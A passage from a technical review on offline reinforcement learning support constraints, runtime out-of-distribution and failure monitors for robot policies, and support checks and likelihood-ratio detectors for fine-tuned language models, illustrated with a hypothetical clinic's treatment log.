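*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to distinguish harmful unseen actions from useful ones. It flags an action as unfamiliar if a diffusion model trained on the data reconstructs it poorly. It then predicts the action's consequences with a learned model of the environment, penalises actions that seem harmful and gives a bonus to those that seem promising. It is competitive with other leading methods, particularly on data from mediocre policies. However, the data contains no outcomes for these actions, so the predictions used to judge them are extrapolations.

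### Adjusting the constraint during training

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, show that one formula connects support constraints, density constraints and behaviour cloning:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) × β(a|s)^(λ/τ)

The setting τ controls how random the policy is, and λ how strongly it favours common actions. In the earlier example, where the good action appears in 5% of cases, τ = 0.5 gives these results:

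| λ | Type of constraint | Probability of the good action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 88% |
| 0.5 | Density | 28% |
| 1 | Between density and cloning | 2% |

At λ = 0, the formula does not depend on how common an action is, and the policy stays within the support only because training fits it to recorded actions. At λ = 1, the policy chooses the good action even less often than the doctors did, because the formula exaggerates the preference for common actions.

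Han and colleagues' algorithm raises λ when the average log β of the policy's actions falls below a set level and lowers it otherwise. In their experiments, λ often rose early in training, when the value estimates were poor, and fell later.

They also tested the method on NeoRL2, a benchmark with seven simulated tasks such as blood-sugar control and nuclear fusion. It has less data than D4RL, and its tasks include delays and outside disturbances. The new method averaged 73.2 points, compared with 64.1 for the best of seven existing methods and 60.9 for the recorded data. Five of the seven existing methods scored below the data. In the blood-sugar task, CQL scored 11.0, compared with 73.9 for the data. Discouraging unsupported actions evidently does not guarantee a policy as good as the one that produced the data.

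### Unfamiliar states

All these constraints apply to actions in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note in the CQL paper that training never computes the value of an unrecorded state, but the finished policy may encounter one. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, identify three causes: an unsupported action that the constraints fail to prevent, randomness in the environment, and an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. The policy has not learned what to do in such a state, so its next action may take it even further from the data.

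Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to find its way back:

1. Take a recorded state s and the state s′ that followed it.
2. Add random noise to s to create an unfamiliar state ŝ.
3. Use a learned model of the environment to predict where the policy's action in ŝ would lead.
4. Penalise the policy by the squared distance between that prediction and s′, with more weight if s′ has a higher value than s.

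The weighting steers the policy towards good recorded states rather than any familiar ones. SCAS averaged 67.5 points on 12 locomotion data sets, compared with 61.3 for the next best method. In the mazes, it averaged 68.5 and IQL averaged 65.4. In a plot of 50,000 states visited by each policy, nearly all of SCAS's states lay within the recorded data, while CQL often reached states with very low values. When Mao and colleagues added noise to the policies' actions during testing, SCAS lost less performance than the other methods.

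The training noise produces only states close to recorded ones. Adding noise to the clinic's measurements might prepare a policy for a patient slightly sicker than any in the log, but it wouldn't prepare the policy for a pregnant patient. The environment model learns from the same log, so its predictions become less reliable as the noise increases.

Another approach makes unfamiliar states harder to reach. In *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) train one model to generate states and actions together. Their policy can pick any latent action within a fixed number of standard deviations of the model's average, and the model decodes it into a real action. The policy solved maze tasks in which two methods that penalise uncertain predictions failed completely.

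### Small risks over many steps

If a policy has a 2% chance of taking an unsupported action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 100 steps is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

To keep the chance below 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.05%. The steps are rarely independent in practice, since one unsupported action can lead to an unfamiliar state where another is more likely.

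Importance weighting needs recorded patients who followed the whole course of treatment, such as five visits on B. The Bellman update eases this requirement because it needs data only on each step, so it can join the first half of one patient's treatment to the second half of another's. This works only if the recorded state captures everything about the past that affects the future. If the first three doses of B have weakened the kidneys and the log doesn't include kidney function, the combined course may be impossible for any real patient.

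### Comparison with causal practice

Offline reinforcement learning and causal inference respond to the same gap at different stages:

| | Causal analysis | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers deal with the gap | After choosing a policy to evaluate | While training the policy |
| What they restrict | The cases or the question | The actions the policy can take |
| How they estimate β | Propensity model | Generative or density model, though some methods need none |
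| What threshold they set | Trimming cut-off, such as 0.1 | ε, a divergence limit or a penalty weight |
| What they usually report | Overlap plots, effective sample size, cases dropped | Average reward in a simulator |

Both approaches give up part of the original goal. Trimming covers fewer patients, while a constrained policy covers all patients but may not be the best policy for any of them. *DOLCE* (2025) similarly notes that the policy chosen by a pessimistic method need not maximise the original value.

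Both also depend on how well β is estimated. Han and colleagues compared two density models and found that one gave some clearly unfamiliar actions too high a probability, which weakened the constraint and lowered the scores on two data sets. The tree that pooled severe and moderate patients had the same kind of error in the clinic.

The two fields differ most in what they report. Gao, Han and both groups led by Mao give simulator scores as their main results, without effective sample sizes or the share of choices outside the ε-support. Some papers include related checks, such as the plot of visited states for SCAS. Diagnostics seem less necessary when researchers can run the finished policy in a simulator, which also lets them compare thresholds. A clinic can do neither safely, and its records may reveal little about a learned policy, as Matsson and colleagues found for sepsis.

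The two fields seem to be moving closer together. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) discusses interval reporting for unsupported actions. But *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that positivity violations still get less attention in decision-making research than the other standard causal assumptions do.

Methods such as SPOT already estimate β, so offline RL researchers could report the same diagnostics as causal analysts with little extra work. They could report how often the estimate for the policy's chosen action falls below ε in recorded states, and how low it goes. For "B for everyone", this would reveal the half of patients that the average in SPOT's constraint hides.

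### Situations that first arise in deployment

A constraint on actions gives no guarantee about situations that first arise after deployment. The log has no data for estimating β for the pregnant patient, but a density model will still return a probability for each drug, and the policy may prescribe any drug the constraint permits based on those probabilities. A separate monitor is needed to detect that the patient is unfamiliar.

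*DiSA-IQL* (2025) gives an example from soft robotics. The training data covered targets on the left of the robot's range, and the tests also included targets on the right. CQL had stable rewards in training but succeeded in only 33.2% of 500 tests. Its movements were sometimes erratic even on the left, so the new targets don't explain all the failures.

New experience can fill gaps in the data, which constraints cannot do. After offline training, Gao and colleagues let their maze policies practise for a million more steps while gradually loosening the constraint. The average score rose from 61 to 96. Failures during such practice are acceptable for a simulated robot, but a clinic would have to try B on severe patients.

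## Detecting unfamiliar situations while a policy is running

Even a well-constrained policy can meet a patient unlike any in its log. A monitor that runs alongside the policy can raise an alarm when this happens. At each step t, the monitor computes a score z from recent observations and actions and compares it with a threshold η:

raise an alarm if zₜ > η

An alarm for unfamiliar situations might stop a robot, switch it to a simpler controller or prompt a request for human help. Researchers usually call the task of detecting these situations *out-of-distribution detection*.

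### What the scores measure

Many scores measure how far the current observation lies from past ones. The Mahalanobis distance does so while allowing for correlations between measurements:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the observation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training observations. Suppose a patient's two blood-pressure readings have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, z is about 4. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, z is 80, because the readings rarely move in opposite directions.

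Density scores work similarly. Researchers fit a probability density p(x) to past observations and score each new observation by −log p(x), which is high for rare ones. With camera images, they often measure distance or density in the features that a neural network extracts from each image.

Reconstruction scores use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then rebuilds it. The score is the size of the rebuilding error. An autoencoder trained only on normal observations tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, but Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) that flexible autoencoders sometimes rebuild those well too.

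A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states. A related score measures how much the predictions of several such models disagree when each is trained on a random resample of the data. Models often disagree more where they had little data, and this score can be computed before the policy acts.

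These scores correspond to different factors in the earlier formula p(s) × β(a|s) × p(y|s, a), so they would flag different problems in the clinic:

| Score | What it examines | Clinic case it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, density or reconstruction error | The situation, p(s) | A pregnant patient |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | The amount of data on the pair (s, a) | A severe patient on B, if the models disagree there |
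| Error of a dynamics model | The result of the pair, p(y\|s, a) | A resistant infection |
| Estimated propensity | The action in that situation, β(a\|s) | A severe patient on B |

The first three rows cover most runtime monitors, while the last is the check that causal analysts use.

### Benchmarks in reinforcement learning

Benchmarks usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

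In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained policies on three simple simulated tasks and then changed the simulator. In a pole-balancing task, for example, they varied gravity from a tenth to ten times its normal value. They scored unfamiliarity by how much a policy's outputs varied across an ensemble of networks, or across runs of one network with random parts switched off. An ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. On a pendulum task, the best AUROC was 0.727, and the ensemble's was 0.619. These numbers overstate typical performance because each is a method's best result across many altered versions of the task.

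Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such tests used either permanent changes, like stronger gravity, or noise that was independent from step to step. A smudge on a camera lens instead causes a series of related errors. To imitate this, they trained policies with independent noise already present. Partway through each test run, they made the noise depend on its own earlier values, for example

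Yₜ = φ × Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ sets the strength of the dependence and εₜ is fresh noise. They kept the overall size of the noise the same, so only the sequence was unusual.

The leading detector at the time, an ensemble of dynamics models, did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, which computes statistics such as autocorrelation over the last ten observations, was the best in 30 of 32 settings. But the dynamics models usually did better on severe versions of the older disturbances.

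They also changed the alarm rule so that small deviations add up over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − average normal score)

Suppose the average normal score is 1 and the threshold is 3. A disturbance that raises every score to 1.5 would never trigger an alarm based on single scores, but the running sum of each score's excess over the average would grow by 0.5 per step and pass 3 at the seventh step.

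*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) detects unfamiliar situations using only a run's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. Its detector matched or beat more complicated ones on standard tests with about 600 times less computation.

OOD-RL-Bench compares detectors in more detail, as of 2026. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight readings and four actions. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs of each of nine disturbances. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of seven disturbances. The other two, missing readings and scrambled readings, were as easy to detect as noise.

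| Disturbance | Best AUROC | Normal steps flagged when 95% of abnormal steps are | Average delay before an alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| All movements amplified | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually amplified | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings out of date | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
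| Movements amplified only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means that no alarm came before the run ended. The last row is the most relevant to unfamiliar actions because the fault appears only with one particular action. The best detector was a dynamics model that takes the action as an input, but it was only slightly better than guessing and never raised an alarm.

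A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. The dynamics model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in normal validation data. A detector based on time-series statistics had a lower average AUROC, 0.839, but took 49 steps.

Detector scores also drift during normal runs, so comparing late abnormal steps with early normal ones can make a detector look much better than it is. One detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared abnormal and normal steps from the same point in a run.

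The results come from one policy in one environment with few variables. The disturbances either alter the recorded readings after the run is over or change the effect of the policy's commands. None makes the policy choose a rare action in a familiar state, so the benchmark doesn't test for the kind of gap in the clinic's log.

### Learning a score from successful runs

Many robots learn from human demonstrations by behaviour cloning. *Rewind-IL* (2026) notes that small errors can take such a robot away from the demonstrated states and then accumulate.

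It is difficult to monitor such a robot with a classifier trained on successes and failures, because failures are hard to collect and come in many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways a single policy failed to put a square nut on a peg. Their method, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns a score only from successful runs, then sets a threshold that varies during the run.

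They compared nine scores, of which five use only the observation, two use only the planned actions and two use both. The most consistent was an observation score called logpZO. It uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into standard random noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output. For standard noise, this is usually close to the number of dimensions, so a familiar observation of 274 numbers should score near 274. An unfamiliar observation tends to score higher.

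### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses the scores from a set of successful runs to limit false alarms. The simplest version uses one threshold for the whole run:

1. Collect n successful runs of the policy that played no part in fitting the score.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm per run.

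With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

Using the peaks matters because a run has many steps, and even a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up.

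FAIL-Detect's threshold follows the usual course of the score, which may be low at the start of a task and higher while the robot grips an object. One group of successful runs gives the average score μₜ at each step. A second group shows how far whole runs stray from that average. For each run in this group, Xu and colleagues find the largest deviation at any step, after dividing by a scaling factor vₜ that can reflect how much scores normally vary at that step. The 95th percentile of these deviations, h, gives the threshold

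ηₜ = μₜ + h × vₜ

Both versions guarantee that a new successful run has at most an α chance of causing any alarm, if it comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. With few calibration runs, α can't be very small. With ten, for example, it must be at least 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch. Random scores would also satisfy it, raising alarms in about 5% of successful runs and 5% of failures. The bound also stops holding when conditions change, which is when a monitor for unfamiliar situations is supposed to be useful.

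Xu and colleagues' experiments show both limits. Using the best score for each task, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. They could identify the best score only after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose one in advance should expect lower accuracy.

In simulation, thresholds set on normal runs still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm. On real robots, the same approach sometimes flagged almost every run when a towel was crumpled or had a new colour, including runs that succeeded. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires knowing about those conditions in advance.

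### Newer monitors

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble. One is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The trained network is usually accurate on familiar inputs and less accurate on new ones.

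The other sign is that the policy's plans are scattered, which the method measures with entropy. It samples many plans from the policy, sorts the planned positions into bins and computes the entropy of the distribution over bins. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight bins between those two routes, the variance is smaller but the entropy is 3 bits, and some of the plans lead straight into the obstacle.

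Across five tasks, the combined method had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. The results depended heavily on the alarm rule:

| Condition for an alarm | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores high | Simpler threshold, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
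| Either score high | Simpler threshold, no guarantee | 100% | 95% |

The conformal band and the simpler threshold tied for the best balanced accuracy when both scores had to be high. The simpler threshold gave earlier warnings, so Römer and colleagues chose it for their main results even though it has no guarantee. They note that the conformal band's guarantee strictly requires separate runs for training and calibration, but they used the same runs for both.

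Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also use a dynamics model in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their model takes four recent camera images and the next four commanded actions and learns what the camera normally shows afterwards. The score measures how unusual the actual image is, given that context. They tested it on four surgical tasks with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, using 19 successful runs per task for calibration.

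| Score | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New model without actions | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | Wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of planned actions | Both | 29.4% | 0% |
| New model | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |

Including the actions helped, but the camera's position mattered more. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by blurring the images or disturbing the tissue. With the wrist camera, the model caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally, so 87.8% is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

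A dynamics score can't replace a check on the situation, because it can miss failures that such a check catches. When a needle started in an unfamiliar position, the new model caught 3 of 20 failures from the fixed camera, while logpZO caught 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that if the recent images are already abnormal, the next one may not look unusual by comparison. But when the robot's movements didn't match its commands, the new model caught all 20 failures from the wrist camera, while logpZO caught 6.

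### Unfamiliar or going wrong

These robot studies count an alarm as correct if the run fails, which is different from detecting a gap in the training data. One of Xu and colleagues' policies learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels. With a green towel, it still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. An alarm in any of those 38 runs would count as a mistake, although a method for detecting situations outside the training data should flag all of them.

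Training a score on successful runs also makes it harder to tell unfamiliar situations from failures. For example, when a nut slips from the gripper, the score rises because successful runs rarely contain that state. The monitor may then be detecting the failure itself, even if the situation just before it was familiar.

Römer and colleagues want a monitor to score failures in familiar conditions higher than successes in unfamiliar ones. That ranking makes sense for predicting failure, but a test of familiarity alone should reverse it. A detection rate of 95.6% therefore measures how well a monitor catches failures, and the monitor could detect unsupported situations at a quite different rate.

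*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise notes that unusual observations do not always lead to failure, and some researchers argue that detecting unfamiliarity is the wrong goal. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) separates detecting unusual situations from identifying failures. A calibrated score first flags anything unusual, and a model that interprets images and text then discards the harmless cases. Reporting the results of each stage would show whether a missed failure was never flagged as unusual or was flagged and then wrongly discarded.

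### Checking the action as well

Most of these scores measure whether the situation is unusual, and few measure whether the action is unusual in that situation. A propensity check would do the latter:

raise an alarm if β(aₜ|sₜ) < ε

It could flag drug B for a severe patient before the patient takes it, whereas a dynamics model's error can be measured only afterwards.

Scores that use the situation and action together don't necessarily fill this gap. Their joint probability is p(s) × β(a|s), which for a moderate patient on B is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A rare kind of patient who makes up 2% of visits and always gets A has the same joint probability. A score based on joint probability therefore doesn't distinguish an unusual action in a common situation from the usual action in a rare one.

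The entropy of the policy's actions doesn't reveal the problem either. A policy that gives B to every severe patient has zero entropy for those patients, even though no doctor ever gave B to a severe patient.

The check would probably be less useful for policies that only imitate than for policies trained to maximise reward, which are more likely to depart from the data. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to give high probability to the demonstrators' actions, so the policy is itself an estimate of β. If the estimate is good and there are four possible actions, the policy will choose actions with a probability below 0.01 in less than 3% of steps.

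Propensities are also hard to estimate for robots. In most of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a single plan has 160 numbers. Römer and colleagues note that many modern policies can generate plans without giving their probabilities. The monitor would still need to check the situation, for cases like the pregnant patient.

Researchers have tested some similar checks. DER, one of the nine scores in FAIL-Detect, models the distribution of actions for a given observation, but Xu and colleagues use it to measure uncertainty rather than to apply a cut-off to β. Römer and colleagues describe an earlier method that predicts failures from a policy's training loss, which roughly indicates how well an action fits the demonstrations.

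Jesson and colleagues tested abstention based on propensity scores for single treatment decisions, with poor results. The robot and control experiments in this section don't test a threshold on β(a|s) separately, so they can't show how much it would add. Researchers could conveniently test this in offline reinforcement learning by running SPOT's policies in a simulator to see whether low estimates of β predict poor results that a check on the situation misses.

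## What support means for a fine-tuned language model

Many robot policies can't provide the probability of a plan, but a language model computes a probability for everything it writes. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one and adds it to the text. Propensities are therefore easy to compute, but a low one is much harder to interpret. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of general text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples or on scores for its own responses.

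### Mapping the terms

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation as a series of decisions. The situation at step t is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token:

sₜ = (x, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁) and aₜ = yₜ

One can also treat the whole response y as a single action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

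π(y|x) = π(y₀|x) × π(y₁|x, y₀) × …

If another language model wrote the logged responses, that model is the behaviour policy, and anyone with access to it can compute β directly. However, Han and Hu note that training software and text-generation software can give different probabilities for the same parameters. If people wrote the responses, an analyst has to estimate β, as with the clinic's doctors.

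In the last column of this table, "tested" means researchers have tried the idea on language models, and "proposed" means it is still an analogy.

| | Causal inference | Offline reinforcement learning | Language models | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Patient's characteristics | State | Prompt plus the text so far | Tested, standard in training |
| Action | Treatment | Action | Next token or whole response | Tested, standard in training |
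| Propensity | Propensity score | Estimate of β(a\|s) | Probability under the model that wrote the text | Tested, standard in training |
| Importance weight | Used to estimate a policy's value | Used to estimate a policy's value | Ratio of two models' probabilities | Tested, mainly for training updates |
| Threshold | Trimming cut-off | ε-support | Minimum token probability | Tested for text quality |
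| Detecting unfamiliar cases | Overlap plot, convex hull | Distance or density score | Likelihood ratio, distance in activations | Tested, with mixed results |
| Declining to act | Hand the case to a doctor | Forbid the action | Withhold the response | Tested |
| Overlap on a summary of the case | Propensity score from a few features | Neighbourhoods of similar actions | Positivity over features of a response | Harm from violations tested, routine check proposed |
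| Worst-case bounds | Manski and smoothness bounds | Pessimistic values | Bounds based on similarity of meaning | Proposed |

### Every token has some probability

The last step in a language model is usually the *softmax* function, which turns a score zᵢ for each token into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, whose exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability in every context. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens during generation, strict positivity therefore always holds when a language model is the behaviour policy, and there is no point in checking it.

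Strict positivity is just as unhelpful when the behaviour policy picks texts from a fixed collection. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) fine-tune models on readers' ratings of randomly assigned texts. They assume overlap, meaning that the model only writes texts that readers had some chance of seeing. If each reader gets one of n texts at random, every text outside the collection has probability 0, so almost anything new that the model writes violates the assumption. They consider the assumption "unlikely to be binding", partly because developers often fine-tune a model on the same kind of text beforehand. That argument is reasonable for kinds of text, but it doesn't apply to exact wording.

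A threshold therefore has to replace strict support. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a language model's probabilities as a mixture of the true distribution of text, P*, and a nearly uniform distribution, Q:

model's probability = λ × P* + (1 − λ) × Q

Training produces the uniform part because a model that gives a token zero probability incurs an infinite loss if that token occurs. Even if only 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that no writer would use there, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one.

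A single token outside the support also changes the context for every later token. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the model samples a word that never followed those four in training, the next four-word context is also new, and the text turns into nonsense. Robots drift into unfamiliar states after unsupported actions in the same way.

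The simplest remedy is to allow only tokens with a probability above ε. After "My name", GPT-2, an early language model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and a threshold of 0.0003 still leaves room for alternatives such as "was". After "The", however, more than ten thousand words may be plausible, and at most 3,333 can have a probability above 0.0003. Hewitt and colleagues therefore lower the threshold when the probabilities are spread out:

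threshold = min(ε, α × exp(−h))

where h is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Take ε = 0.0009, α = 0.03 and ten thousand equally likely words, each with a probability of 0.0001. A fixed threshold would reject them all, while the adjusted one is 0.000003 and accepts them all. Human judges found long documents written with this rule more plausible than those from earlier methods. That is evidence about the quality of the text, and it doesn't show that the rule can find gaps in fine-tuning data, although some training methods do apply a similar threshold to the tokens in a reward model's data.

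### Small differences multiply

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives each token of a response 1.1 times the probability that the base model gave it. No single token looks unusual, but over 500 tokens the importance weight is

1.1⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰

Differences also add up when some tokens raise the ratio and others lower it. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the weights average 1, then 1,000 logged responses have an effective sample size of about 7. Han and Hu warn that the ratios can span several orders of magnitude in the long records of *agents*, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

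Weighting each token separately avoids the multiplication, but it corrects only the choice of token. The text before that token still comes from the old model. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off: token ratios are biased but have low variance, while the full ratio is unbiased but has high variance. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a compromise, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

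(π(y|x) / β(y|x))^(1/length)

The geometric mean of the per-token ratios is 1.1 in the example at any length, so one threshold can serve for short and long responses. However, it is no longer a correct importance weight, and averaging can hide a crucial token, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. If one token has a ratio of 1,000 and the other 499 have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is only 1.014.

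Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure response-level support without averaging. Their *coverage profile* is the share of the target policy's responses for which

π(y|x) / β(y|x) ≥ N

for a chosen N. As N grows without limit, only responses that β can never produce remain, so the share becomes the support divergence that Sachdeva and colleagues use. A finite N gives a graded version that still works when every response has some probability. It also has a practical interpretation, because the share indicates how often the best of roughly N responses drawn from β will fall short of the target policy.

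In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile did not. An analyst can measure coverage on logged responses if both policies' probabilities are available, but not if either policy is the unknown distribution of human writing.

### Rare wording is not rare meaning

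Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a language model to answer patients' messages, and a patient asks how to take a twice-daily heart tablet. Here are two possible replies:

- "Imbibe one tablet at cockcrow and its twin at eventide."
- "Skip the tablets this week and take them all on Sunday."

A threshold on token probabilities could easily flag the harmless advice about cockcrow because it uses improbable words, and pass the dangerous advice about Sunday because it consists of common words in an ordinary order.

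A language model divides probability among different wordings of the same advice. If the model is certain to recommend taking a tablet with food, but can word this advice in a million equally likely ways, each exact reply has a probability of one in a million. The relevant propensity is the total over all the wordings, and nobody can list them all. The clinic's original log didn't have this problem, because "drug B" was a single action however the doctor wrote it down.

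### Which data define support

A fine-tuned model has usually been trained on several datasets, and a request can resemble examples in one but not in the others. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic's assistant: "My dog has eaten two of my heart tablets. What should I do?"

| Data | Contents | Similar requests? | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages and books, including veterinary advice | Yes | The model may lack the relevant facts |
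| Demonstrations | Staff replies to patients about their own care | No | The model has no example of the reply the clinic wants |
| Preference pairs | Two replies to a patient's question, with a rater's choice | No | The reward model's score is an extrapolation |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | Patients' questions about their own health | No | Training never scored a reply to this kind of request |

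If a patient asks a clinic's fine-tuned assistant about a dog, the assistant will probably write a fluent answer based on what it learned in pretraining. But the fine-tuning data don't show whether it should give advice or tell the patient to call a vet. Comparing the message with the pretraining text would not reveal this gap.

Researchers have to choose the reference data for each check. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use post-training data because they believe models learn most of their safe behaviour at that stage. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, uses a sample of normal inputs for the intended use, whether or not similar text appeared in pretraining.

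### The likelihood ratio as a detector

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

S(x) = probability of x under the base model / probability of x under the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the fine-tuning data, so a high ratio of the base model's probability to the fine-tuned model's suggests that a text is unlike those data. A rare drug name or a long sentence lowers both probabilities, and much of that effect cancels in the ratio.

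The method works very well when the unfamiliar text is quite different from the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on posts from online discussion groups and tested them on film reviews and other text. The ratio's AUROC was at least 0.995 in every test. The fine-tuned model's probability alone had an AUROC as low as 0.008, which means the unfamiliar text almost always got a higher probability than the posts. This happened because the posts were long, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

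Unfamiliar requests are harder to detect when they come from the same general domain as the familiar ones. On CLINC150, a collection of short user requests, the ratio had an AUROC of about 0.92. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, it also flagged 38% to 40% of the familiar ones. A competing method that used the labels of the 150 familiar request types had an AUROC of 0.98.

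The ratio can also fail on text to which both models assign low probability. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on legitimate messages and used spam as the unfamiliar text. The ratio detected spam better than probability alone in Enron emails (AUROC of 0.99 versus 0.72), but worse in text messages (0.81 to 0.87 versus 0.96). The researchers attribute the worse result to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which break the assumption that unfamiliar text is still ordinary language.

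For question-answering systems, they let the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed several versions of the ratio. These are some of the AUROCs for telling general questions from those in the model's specialty:

| Specialty | General questions from | Question only | Answer only | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
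| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Only the ratio for the answer alone was above 0.5 in every row. The last column is the closest to a propensity check, since it compares the two models' probabilities of an action in a given situation. It worked best for the mathematics model but often did worse than guessing for the law model. Without test data, someone setting up such a detector would have had little reason to pick the version that worked.

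Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a similar ratio to keep an assistant on topic. They train a small guide model only on text from the permitted domain. The system releases a response of n tokens only if

log₂( assistant's probability of the response / guide's probability ) ≤ k × n

The method tries up to T responses and abstains if none passes. The threshold grows with response length because the ratio of the assistant's probability to the guide's does. In the paper's example, the assistant gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic response and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. Each token therefore multiplies the ratio by 2 in an on-topic response and by 10 in an off-topic one. A fixed limit of one million would reject on-topic responses of 20 tokens or more and accept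 off-topic responses of up to six tokens. A limit that grows by a factor of 5 per token accepts the on-topic responses and rejects the off-topic ones at any length.

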